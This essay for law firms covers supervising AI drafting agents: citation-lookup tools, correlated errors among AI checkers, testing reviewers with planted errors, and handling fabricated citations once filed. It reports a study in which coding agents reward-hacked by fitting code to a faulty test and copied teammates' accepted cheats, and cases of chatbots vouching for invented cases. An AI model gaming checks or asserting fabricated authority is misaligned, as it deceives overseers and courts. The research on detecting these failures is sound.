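CourtListener is a free database of American court decisions run by a nonprofit, the Free Law Project. The project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API* describes a service that extracts case citations from a text and looks them up among about 18 million. For each citation, it returns the matching case, several possible matches or an error. The service does not check statutes, law journals or short references such as "*Id.*", so a brief can pass with errors in any of these. AI agents can also search the database directly, as O'Diah (2026) announced in *CourtListener is now available inside Claude*.

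In LawSites' *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI* (2025), lawyer and journalist Bob Ambrogi describes testing a product that relies on this database. In about 50 seconds it marked every invented case in the *Mata* filing as invalid. Ambrogi then added a few fake cases to one of his own appeal briefs, and the tool caught those too. But it also marked real cases as invalid, including some that had only a Westlaw reference, which it could not match. Another failed because the brief shortened "United States Department of Justice" to "U.S. Dep't of Justice", and the tool required a closer match.

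A "not found" result therefore means somebody should check other sources. When Liu and colleagues searched for 27,949 distinct citations from real appeal briefs, CourtListener lacked about 10% of them. They later gave AI checkers 132 genuine citations that could not be found in the database. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 66% of them and GPT-5 flagged 25%. GPT-5 did better partly because it tried other sources. In one case it found a court document that quoted the missing decision.

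### Having a second model read the decision

The brief in *Farris* would have passed a check that its sources exist, because all of them were real. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson explain in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that a checker needs the text of each cited decision to find false quotations and descriptions.

The same researchers tested how well AI agents do this. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before AI drafting was common, and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 AI-written descriptions of real cases, most of them wrong. The agents could search CourtListener and the web and read the decisions they found. The results for two of the checkers, on 390 excerpts, were:

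| Planted error | Caught by GPT-5 | Caught by Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Case does not exist | 100% | 94% |
| Name and reference do not match | 100% | 84% |
| Quotation altered | 95% | 72% |
| Case described falsely | 83% | 66% |
| Wrong page number | 53% | 4% |
| All errors | 84% | 63% |

GPT-5 caught more errors but also raised many more false alarms. Only 41% of the passages it flagged were wrong, compared with 76% for Claude Code. Both did worst on page numbers, which free databases often lack. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, which may do better. But the typical excerpt had only two citations, and GPT-5 still ran out of its 30 permitted steps on 30% of the excerpts. A full brief would need many more steps.

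Access to sources made a large difference. GPT-5 caught 58% of the errors when it could not search. An AI judge that cannot open the decision can only compare a claim with what it learned in training, which is how ChatGPT came to assure Schwartz that *Varghese* was real. Several products for lawyers now look up the case and have an AI read it. In *Fighting Hallucinations*, Black advises lawyers to find out which databases a product uses and how accurate it is before buying it.

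### When two checkers miss the same errors

Adding a second checker seems an easy way to catch what the first one missed. Suppose each misses a share *p* of errors. The share that both miss is

p² + correlation × p × (1 − p)

The correlation is 0 if the two checkers' misses are unrelated and 1 if they always miss the same errors. With *p* at 10% and no correlation, 1% of errors get past both checkers. With a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% do (0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9). Of the 20 flawed items a day in the running example, one checker would miss two on average. Adding a second, independent checker would cut this to 0.2 a day, but adding one with a correlation of 0.5 would only cut it to 1.1.

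AI models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. In a larger set of 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

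An AI judge is too generous to a model that makes the same mistakes it does, because it marks those mistakes as correct. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models mark other models' answers to difficult exam questions without an answer key. Each judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy. One of Alibaba's Qwen models rated a smaller Qwen model above a more accurate Llama model. In a separate comparison of 130 models, the mistakes of the more capable models were more alike.

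An AI judge is especially likely to accept its own errors. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models checked wrong answers to questions about medical images without being told which model had produced them. They were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was their own. A firm should therefore avoid having a model check drafts that the same model wrote, even in a fresh session.

Switching to another company's model may help only a little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 models on true and false statements, reading each model's verdicts from its internal activity. The errors of two models from the same family had an average correlation of 0.36, compared with 0.26 for models from different families. But both models accepted 9.8% of the false statements in same-family pairs and 8.9% in mixed pairs. With a second way of reading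 the models, mixed pairs did slightly worse.

An accurate second checker is usually a better choice than one that is merely different from the first. If two checkers each miss 10% of errors, the formula gives a joint miss rate of 4.2% at a correlation of 0.36. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers the joint miss rate to 3.3%, while halving each checker's miss rate and keeping the correlation at 0.36 lowers it to 2.0%.

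None of these studies measured how often two citation checkers miss the same errors. A database lookup should be more independent of the drafting model than any AI judge, because it does not rely on a model's memory. It is also the cheapest check, so it makes sense to run it first.

### Panels of judges and repeated answers

Some firms may hope to solve the problem by asking many models and trusting the majority. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families. One task was to decide whether a statement followed from a short text, contradicted it or did neither, which resembles checking whether a court decision supports a claim. The right answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen.

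Kohli measured the panel's value as the number of independent votes that would carry the same information:

effective votes = judges / (1 + (judges − 1) × average correlation)

With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.391, this gives 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2 independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time. Some of these errors may be matters of opinion, because Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed. Adding judges would hardly have helped, since at this correlation even an unlimited number of them would be worth only 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6 votes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a different panel of ten judges was worth about 3.5 votes.

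Asking one model the same question many times is an even weaker check. In Ding (2026), *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, 53 people put difficult questions to models 50 times each. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in about three-quarters of the results, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those results. The error rate would not carry over to routine legal work, because GPT-4.1 is an old model and the questions were very hard, but lawyers could still mistake consistency for accuracy.

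Voting rules also cannot pick the right answer when every model gives a wrong one. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) studied 67 leading models and estimated that all of them failed together on about 5% of a set of mathematics problems, more than twice as often as a standard model of shared errors predicted.

People may make better second checkers than AI systems because their errors overlap less. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people's errors. But forecasting is quite different from checking a brief, and two lawyers who trust the same colleague can also miss the same error.

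Using several agents helps a supervisor most when their answers differ. Suppose three agents research the same question, and only one cites a recent appeals decision that goes against the client. A majority vote would discard the most important result. A lawyer who opens every case that only one agent found may catch an omission that no citation checker would detect.

### Agents that see one another's work

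Comparing answers works only if the agents worked separately. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, mainly on what happens when they can read their teammates' work. Reward hacking means getting a passing mark by exploiting a flaw in the marking.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the fault. In the first experiment, only 7% of agents working alone cheated. Other agents could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions, which usually labelled each one as accepted or rejected. These results come from several of the experiments:

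| What the agent saw in the record | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| The same, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had assessed | 34% |

The last row matters most for anyone who relies on an AI checker. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the code also cheated. Catching a bad item does not protect the rest of the work if other agents can still read it.

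In networks of 256 agents, where each could see six neighbours' work, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents helped most before anyone had accepted the bad code. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated in that case, compared with 82% when the record showed the code as accepted.

Vaid acknowledges that all the tasks involved programming and that most experiments began with a planted cheat. Most also used a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, but Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. The experiments also did not measure honest mistakes, such as an agent unknowingly repeating a colleague's false citation.

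Still, they give a supervisor good reason to control what agents share. Agents whose answers will be compared should not see each other's drafts. A draft should enter the firm's store of approved work only after the full check, because agents may treat its approval as permission to do what it did. Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected work stops the spread, but keeping it out of shared folders is an easy precaution. Starting a fresh agent for each task may also help. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated, compared with 32% without any earlier exposure.

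### The case for AI supervisors

Megan Ma, of Stanford's legal technology centre CodeX, and John Nay, who runs a company that sells AI agents for regulatory work, want AI to do more of the supervising. In an essay written after the *Mata* sanctions, they argue that professional rules describe responsible use but not how lawyers can ensure it from moment to moment. They compare the lawyer to the driver of a partly automated car, who needs an alarm to signal when to take the wheel. Their "supervisory AI agent" would monitor the work continuously, compare it with the relevant rules and send doubtful cases to a human expert.

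The essay's example is a chatbot that answers questions about one area of regulation. One supervisory agent decides whether each question falls within that area and sends those that don't, with the chatbot's answers, to a lawyer. Two more agents end the conversation if they detect an attack or personal data. The essay gives no error rates. In a later version, Norm Ai (2025), Nay's company, calls the example a simple illustration and not a full solution.

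The proposal would save the lawyer a lot of time. Suppose a checker misses 10% of flawed items and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones, and the lawyer reads only the flagged items. An agent that produces ten items a day would need about 15 minutes of the lawyer's time for review and repairs, instead of 70. With 360 minutes a day, the lawyer could supervise 24 agents instead of five.

But more errors would get out, because a flawed item now escapes if either the checker or the lawyer misses it. If the lawyer also misses 10%, the share of flawed items that escape is:

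| Arrangement | Misses independent | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer reads everything, no checker | 10% | 10% |
| Lawyer and checker both go through everything | 1% | 5.5% |
| Lawyer reads only what the checker flags | 19% | 14.5% |

The same checker can therefore cut escaped errors by up to nine-tenths or nearly double them, depending on how the lawyer uses it. With 24 agents and independent misses, about 2.3 flawed items would get out each day, compared with 0.25 for five agents under full review. Using the checker as a filter suits low-risk work that a supervisor might otherwise only sample. For court filings, the lawyer should still read everything and use the checker as an additional review.

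Someone must also supervise the checker. If Ma and Nay's supervisory agent wrongly classifies a question as within the chatbot's area, the lawyer never sees it and has no reason to suspect a problem. Adding another AI to watch the first wouldn't solve this, because someone would have to supervise that AI too. Gorbett and colleagues observe that people who use AI to oversee AI assume the checker and the model it checks fail differently, but almost never test this assumption.

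The objection is right, but it is not a reason to reject the proposal. A lawyer can supervise a checker without repeating all its work, by testing it on known errors and reading a random sample of the items it passed. That takes hours a month instead of hours a day. Until someone has done both, a supervisor has no good basis for leaving the passed items unread.

### Testing a checker on planted errors

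A firm could start with 200 citations that a lawyer has already checked against the sources. It would leave 100 unchanged and plant one error in each of the others, using each of the five error types from Liu and colleagues 20 times. If the checker misses ten of the planted errors, its miss rate is about 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 18%. If it flags five of the unchanged citations, its false-alarm rate is about 5%.

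The firm should also calculate the miss rate for each type of error, since a checker can have a good average and still rarely notice false descriptions. Twenty errors of one type are few for this purpose, because even if the checker catches all 20, its miss rate could be as high as 15% by the 3/*n* shortcut. The firm should plant more of the errors that would do the most harm.

Liu and colleagues took some useful precautions. When they replaced a case's name or reference with a false one, they did so throughout the brief, so that a checker could not find the error just by noticing an inconsistency. They altered only a word or two in each quotation. They also found that the supposedly clean briefs contained more than ten human typing errors, which the AI checker had correctly flagged. A firm that doesn't first confirm that its supposedly sound citations are correct may count such catches as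 false alarms.

The researchers warn that planted errors can be easier to find than real ones, so the test should include mistakes that the firm's own agents have made and lawyers have caught. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring each judge separately for each model it will assess, because a judge that is strict with one model may be lenient with another. Some test items should also contain an error caused by a faulty instruction that the agents and the checker share, such as an outdated template.

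Vendors may advertise the share of a checker's flags that are correct, but this figure depends on how many errors the test contained. For a checker with a 10% miss rate and a 5% false-alarm rate:

| Share of citations that are false | False citations caught per 1,000 | False alarms per 1,000 | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 25 | 95% |
| 5% | 45 | 48 | 49% |
| 2% | 18 | 49 | 27% |

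If an AI checker raises three false alarms for every real error it catches, lawyers may soon start dismissing its flags, so a firm should estimate this ratio for its own work before buying the checker.

The same test can show whether a second checker is worth adding. Suppose two checkers each miss ten of the 100 planted errors. If their misses were independent, about one error would get past both. If six get past both, the correlation between their misses is (0.06 − 0.01) / 0.09, or about 0.56, and the second checker catches only four of the ten errors that the first one missed. A firm can also compare a checker with a lawyer this way.

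The firm should repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model or the database. Between tests, the supervisor can use a partial check from Gorbett and colleagues that needs no answer key. The supervisor asks the checker in one session whether *Washington* upheld the longer sentence, and in another whether it reversed that sentence. A checker that answers yes to both must be wrong about one. A checker that confidently answers yes to only the false statement will still pass, so passing does not prove that a checker is reliable.

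## Keeping human review from becoming a formality

A firm that tests its AI checkers on planted errors should test its human reviewers too. In the running example, the lawyer misses 10% of flawed items, which may be optimistic.

Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, audited 100 debt cases in which a California court had entered a default judgment, meaning that the claimant won because the defendant did not respond. In 37 cases, the court should have required the claimant to correct errors in the papers first. In four others, it should have awarded less, and in another four it should not have entered a default judgment. In a separate sample of 100 requests, the court rejected none for failing the requirements the researchers examined, although six had defects serious enough to rule out judgment. Court staff have only a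 few minutes per case to check about a dozen requirements, but experiments with AI show that people miss many errors even when they have time to look.

### Trust in output that is usually right

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic programming skills to complete six small tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but broke one of the written requirements. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read the code, test it and keep working until they were satisfied.

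Participants missed 43 of 71 silent defects (61%). In 34 of those cases, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. A supervisor therefore learns little by asking reviewers how sure they are. Time spent on a task was a better sign. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, although some of the extra time probably went to fixing the code.

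An obvious failure made people more careful, but not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task in which the checks had visibly failed, but one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but they fit *Withers*, where one lawyer repeated the error two months after apologising. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), a survey of 380 Indian law students, those who had come across fabricated citations reported checking more often. These are self-reports, so they are weak evidence of how carefully the students checked.

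Warnings also have a limited effect. Scientific American describes an experiment in which Boston University researchers warned students that ChatGPT was unreliable at summarising academic sources and at complex mathematics. The students then checked its summaries more often, but not its mathematics.

Experience helps reviewers resist wrong advice, but experts still sometimes defer to it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. The researchers had made up the suggestions, so the experiment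 measured trust in supposed AI advice, not a real product's performance.

### Rare errors and long sessions

People also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, as researchers have found in airport baggage screening and radiology. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and normal. When only 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51% of those images. Taking the majority verdict of seven students made the miss rate higher, because most of them tended to make the same mistake.

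The participants were students looking at cells, with no AI involved, so 51% is not a forecast for lawyers. The effect is still a concern because only 5% of the items in the running example are flawed, and better models will make flaws rarer. Suppose the agents improve until 1% of items are flawed, and the lawyer, now finding almost nothing wrong, starts to miss 30% of flaws instead of 10%. The lawyer would then pass 400 × 0.01 × 0.30 = 1.2 flawed items a day, compared with 0.4 at the old miss rate, and half the benefit of the better agents would be lost.

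Attention also declines over time. In Norman Mackworth's experiments of the 1940s, people watched a clock hand for two hours and tried to report every double jump. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) calls this decline over long monitoring periods well documented.

Reading a contract is more engaging than watching a clock hand, so a lawyer's attention may last longer. Dissanayake's participants caught more defects in the second half of their session, after seeing their results on the first three tasks, which suggests that feedback can outweigh tiredness for a while. There is little direct evidence on how quickly lawyers tire when checking AI drafts.

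### Approving requests by reflex

Agents that ask for permission before acting turn review into a series of quick yes-or-no decisions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about AI agents and users' files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, a setting some people choose to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time. They accepted familiar prompts out of habit and sometimes skipped review entirely when under pressure to deliver.

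People who approve many actions may still be supervising carefully. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt their agents more often. These users may be watching for trouble instead of judging every step.

People also approve bad requests when they are not tired. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each from a simulated agent. Half of the requests would have broken the user's instructions, and volunteers who saw an ordinary approval prompt accepted 55% of these. Twelve decisions are unlikely to exhaust anyone, so the main problem was probably that the prompt left out information the volunteers needed.

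### Losing the skill to judge

Reviewers need to know the work well enough to recognise a mistake. In Dissanayake's experiment, beginners caught 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. People who often delegated work to AI did no better than those who rarely did, so practice in running agents did not make up for weaker programming skills.

In *Who Learns to Think Like a Lawyer?*, Cline argues that AI may stop junior lawyers from acquiring such skill. Associates learn by writing drafts, making mistakes and having a senior lawyer correct them. If an agent writes the draft, the associate has to review it without the experience that drafting would have provided. Cline considers a competent AI draft worse than no draft for someone who is still learning. The main evidence comes from aviation, where one study found that pilots' manual flying depended on recent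 hands-on practice rather than total hours.

A trial with law students was more encouraging. According to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, four professors randomly divided about 100 students into two groups, one of which used AI to synthesise legal sources. That group did 50% to 70% better on the task and also did better on the next one, a legal analysis that everyone wrote without AI. But when everyone used AI to revise their memos, some of the stronger drafts got worse. The trial shows that using AI early in a task need not weaken the reasoning that follows. However, it covered only one sequence of tasks, so it does not rule out the gradual loss of skill that worries Cline.

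### The case against relying on human oversight

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue more broadly in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing AI agents wears down the abilities that oversight requires. People who mostly approve an agent's work have fewer occasions to look for evidence or question a conclusion, so they get worse at both. As agents become more capable, people need to step in less often and are less prepared when they do. Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983.

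Mitchell and colleagues add a possible risk specific to modern AI, though they do not measure it. Developers use people's approvals to train and evaluate their systems. If tired reviewers approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training could produce more of them and weaken later reviews further.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as the plan unfolds. This reply works well for agents that act while someone watches, but less well for legal drafting, where a lawyer can read the finished document before anyone relies on it.

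Many policies let public bodies use risky algorithms as long as an official reviews the results. In a harsher criticism from 2022, Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argued that people cannot reliably do this job. He also argued that requiring it can do harm, because it makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt, distracts from whether to use the system at all, and leaves an official to take the blame. A law firm could make the same mistake by telling clients that "a lawyer reviews everything" without knowing how many errors the lawyer catches.

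Outsiders can rarely tell from public documents where an AI agent can be stopped. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 public papers and documents about agents. Forty clearly described how the agent used its tools, but only six showed where a person or a rule could stop it. Developers may have controls they do not describe, so these numbers do not show how many agents lack them.

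The best reply to these critics is that firms can design oversight and measure how well it works. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. A buyer who compared only their accuracy would have missed the difference in staff time.

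This reply does not defeat Green's argument, because most firms have not made such measurements. Green wanted public bodies to produce evidence that human oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and the same condition would be sensible for law firms. A firm that does not know what its reviewers miss cannot tell clients or regulators how much protection their review provides.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

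The most direct test is to plant known errors in the work and count how many the reviewer catches. If a firm plants 20 over a month and the reviewer catches 14, the estimated miss rate is 6/20, or 30%. At that rate, 6 of the 20 flawed items a day in the running example would get through, three times the two that the example assumed. Even with five agents, the daily chance of missing at least one error would be about 53%, up from 22%.

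Because the test includes only 20 errors, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is wide, from about 12% to 54%, and the number of escaped errors could be anywhere from 2.4 to 11 a day. The result is still good evidence that the reviewer's true miss rate is above 10%, since a reviewer with that rate would miss six or more of 20 only about 1% of the time. But it does not show that this reviewer is worse than a colleague who caught 16.

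If the reviewer missed 30 of 100 planted errors, the interval would narrow to 21% to 40%. But reviewing 100 extra items at 6 minutes each takes ten hours. A small firm could combine its reviewers' results to judge the process as a whole, and use individual scores only to identify reviewers who miss most of the errors.

The test can also change the behaviour it measures. Planting all 20 errors in one day's 400 items would double the share of flawed items from 5% to 10%. Since people tend to catch more errors when errors are common, the reviewer might do better than on a normal day. Planting one a day for 20 working days would avoid most of this problem.

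Reviewers may improve if they learn what they missed. In Dissanayake's experiment, they caught 10 of 36 silent defects before seeing any results and 18 of 35 afterwards. The experiment had no comparison group without feedback, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

Epping and colleagues have stronger evidence from a field experiment, though it didn't involve AI output. They had 290 people label cell images on a medical website. A third of the images were test items with immediate feedback, and cancerous cells made up 20% of the other images throughout. When the share of cancerous cells among the test items rose from 20% to 50%, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the other images but raised more false alarms. A law firm could likewise give reviewers a short practice set with many errors before a long check, and accept that they will question more items that are correct.

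The firm must keep a list of planted errors and remove each one before the item goes out. An invented case is just as unacceptable in court if it was planted as a test. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that firms may use the data for other purposes, such as judging staff performance. A firm should therefore tell reviewers about the test in advance and agree on who will see their scores.

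### Forming a view first

In two experiments, people judged defendants in simulated criminal cases with advice from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice made them less accurate, particularly if they saw it before reaching their own judgment. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers record their own view before seeing the AI's, which also leaves evidence that they formed one.

Working out an answer before reading the agent's takes too long to do for every item, and Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users may dislike tools designed to stop them from relying too much on AI. The method suits a few questions on which a case depends. For example, before opening an agent's memo on whether a claim is too late, the lawyer could work out the deadline from the file and write it down, since a different date in the memo would mean that at least one of the two is wrong.

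### Putting source passages beside each claim

Worledge and colleagues built an AI assistant for the court in their audit and tested it with 66 law students. The assistant recommended whether each legal requirement was met and showed the supporting passages from the case file. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. Students who had the assistant were 4.9 percentage points more accurate and took 26% less time per requirement than those who didn't.

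The gains were largest where students had to search through many pages. Accuracy on the date of the last payment and whether the claim was in time rose from 78% to 88%. However, the share of defective addresses that students caught fell from 75% to 67% with the assistant, a difference of only two cases.

The other students had neither the recommendations nor the passages, so the trial does not show how much the passages contributed. It also lasted only four hours, which is too short to show whether people would eventually stop opening the passages. Hossain and colleagues cite another study in which a display helped people find errors in agents' work faster but increased their false confidence. Source passages make checking quicker, but a firm still needs to plant errors to find out whether reviewers read the passages.

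### Fewer and more informative approvals

Asking for approval less often seems likely to reduce fatigue. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. One group approved or refused every action. Another first set standing rules on spending, sending, deleting and access to private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

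The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but the people who used them blocked 40% of the unwanted actions, compared with 60% in the group that judged every action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions that came up. Yan assigned some later recruits only to the group with rules, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, the results give no evidence that people use the attention they save to judge the remaining requests more carefully.

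Better information seems to help more. Hossain and colleagues used the example of a user who lets an agent send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file and asks permission to send it. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, so a reviewer who sees only the final step has no reason to refuse. The researchers compared four versions of the approval screen:

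| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the next step | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the next step | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

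Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The difference between the last two versions could be due to chance, since each group had only 20 people. Even with the best version, participants approved almost a quarter of the forbidden requests.

An approval screen for a law firm should therefore state the result of the action, such as "This sends the client's medical records to the opposing lawyer", and quote the instruction that limits the action. Shi and DiFranzo advise placing approvals before steps that are consequential and hard to reverse. For a few of these steps, such as filing a document, a firm can avoid approving by reflex by choosing "never" and having a lawyer take the step.

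### Shorter review sessions

Mitchell and colleagues propose compulsory breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks, but they report no trial of these measures on people who review AI work. A firm could run its own trial by planting errors in the first and last hours of a review session. It would probably need many sessions to get a clear result. If a reviewer missed two of 20 errors in the first hour and six of 20 in the last, a difference at least that large would arise by chance almost a quarter of the time.

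In the meantime, the supervisor in the running example should take short breaks during the six hours of daily review. Breaks take little time, and the supervisor can also read the riskiest items first, before getting tired.

### Practice without AI

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI. Cline notes a precedent in aviation, where regulators advise giving pilots opportunities to fly manually and testing their skills periodically. The benefit for lawyers is plausible but unproven.

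One way to do this is to have an associate research a question by hand and then compare the answer with an agent's. The associate gets practice and forms a view before seeing the AI's, and the comparison may reveal cases that the agent left out. The main drawback is the time it takes. If a brief takes 20 hours to research and write by hand, as in the earlier comparison, one each quarter would take 80 hours a year per lawyer. A two-hour research question each month would take 24 hours a year.

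## What to do when an error gets through, and who should bear the blame

Even a rested reviewer with good sources misses some errors, and a few of those will reach a court or a client. A firm needs to decide beforehand how it will respond in the first few hours, because courts have sometimes punished a lawyer's response to an error more heavily than the error itself.

### The first day

Suppose opposing counsel emails to say she cannot find a case cited in the lawyer's brief. The lawyer searches Westlaw and Lexis and cannot find it either. The citation came from a research note that an agent wrote three weeks earlier. The note went into the firm's shared library, where eight other agents could read it, and 12 documents now rely on the false case.

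The lawyer should first stop those eight agents. At ten items a day each, together they finish one about every six minutes, so waiting until one o'clock could add 40 items to check. The lawyer should also move the note to a place no agent can read, but keep it as evidence. In the Upper Tribunal's *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), the immigration solicitor Zubair Rasheed blamed false citations partly on an old template. He had deleted the template and could not tell the judges clearly what kind of document it had been.

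Next, the lawyer tells the court and the opponent. The Ninth Circuit's *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), a disciplinary order from the federal appeals court for the western states, gives the clearest instructions. A lawyer who has filed a hallucination must notify both immediately, describe the kind of error, and disclose how it happened. The lawyer does not have to finish investigating first, since the court says that candour includes admitting uncertainty. A first notice might read: "The case cited on page 9 does not exist. It came from a research note written by an AI agent. We are checking the rest of the brief and will report by Friday."

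The lawyer must then deal with the argument that relied on the false case. Deleting the citation leaves a statement of law unsupported. Replacing it with a real case is better, provided that a lawyer has read the new case and the lawyer making the correction says openly that the old one never existed. If no real case supports the point, the lawyer should withdraw it and anything that depends on it.

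Lawyers must also tell a current client about a material error, under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 481 (2018). An error is material if it is reasonably likely to harm the client, or if it would reasonably make the client consider changing lawyers even if it does no harm. A fake case in a filed brief will usually meet the second test. The client may also need advice from someone else, because the lawyer has an interest in playing down the error.

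### Tracing the other documents

A search for the false case's name finds nine of the 12 documents. A search for its reference number finds one more, in which an agent had shortened the name. The last two state the supposed rule without citing any case, so no search for the citation can find them. The firm finds them only because it kept a log of which agents had opened the note.

| Where the false case turned up | Documents | What the lawyer does |
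|---|---|---|
| Briefs already filed | 3 | Notifies each court and opponent, and withdraws or openly replaces the support |
| Brief due on Thursday | 1 | Holds it and repeats the full citation check |
| Letters to opposing lawyers | 2 | Corrects them in writing |
| Advice letters to clients | 4 | Tells each client and redoes the advice |
| Internal notes | 2 | Marks them as withdrawn and looks for work that used them |

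An agent that invented one case may have invented others. The lawyer should check every citation in the original note, then look at what else the agent produced under the same instructions. In three weeks, it will have finished 150 items. If a tenth of them have the same fault, a random sample of 30 has a 97% chance of including at least one faulty item, and the lawyer can read the sample in three hours. Whatever the result, the lawyer should also check every filed document in full.

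The three filed briefs alone take 18 hours at six hours each, or three days of the supervisor's review time. Nobody reviews the other agents' work during those days, so the agents have to stay paused unless another lawyer takes over.

Reuse on this scale has already happened without large teams of agents. In *OShea v Novak* (2025), a federal court dealt with a lawyer who had repeated invented authority in eight related cases. In *LNU*, the same invented case, "Eduardo v. Garland", appeared in two separate appeals. Rasheed's firm could not trace its errors. His brother, a junior caseworker, had drafted the document containing the false citations. When the judges asked how many other cases the brother had worked on, Rasheed suggested two, three or four, and added, "Nothing is for sure." The firm's spreadsheet of who had worked on what had no entry for the case.

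The lawyer should correct all three briefs, not only the one the opponent complained about, because the duty to correct false statements to a court does not depend on the odds of getting caught. If the other two are left uncorrected and each has an independent 20% chance of exposure, there is a 36% chance that somebody will find the false case in at least one of them. By then the lawyer will have known about it for weeks.

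### How candour changed the outcome

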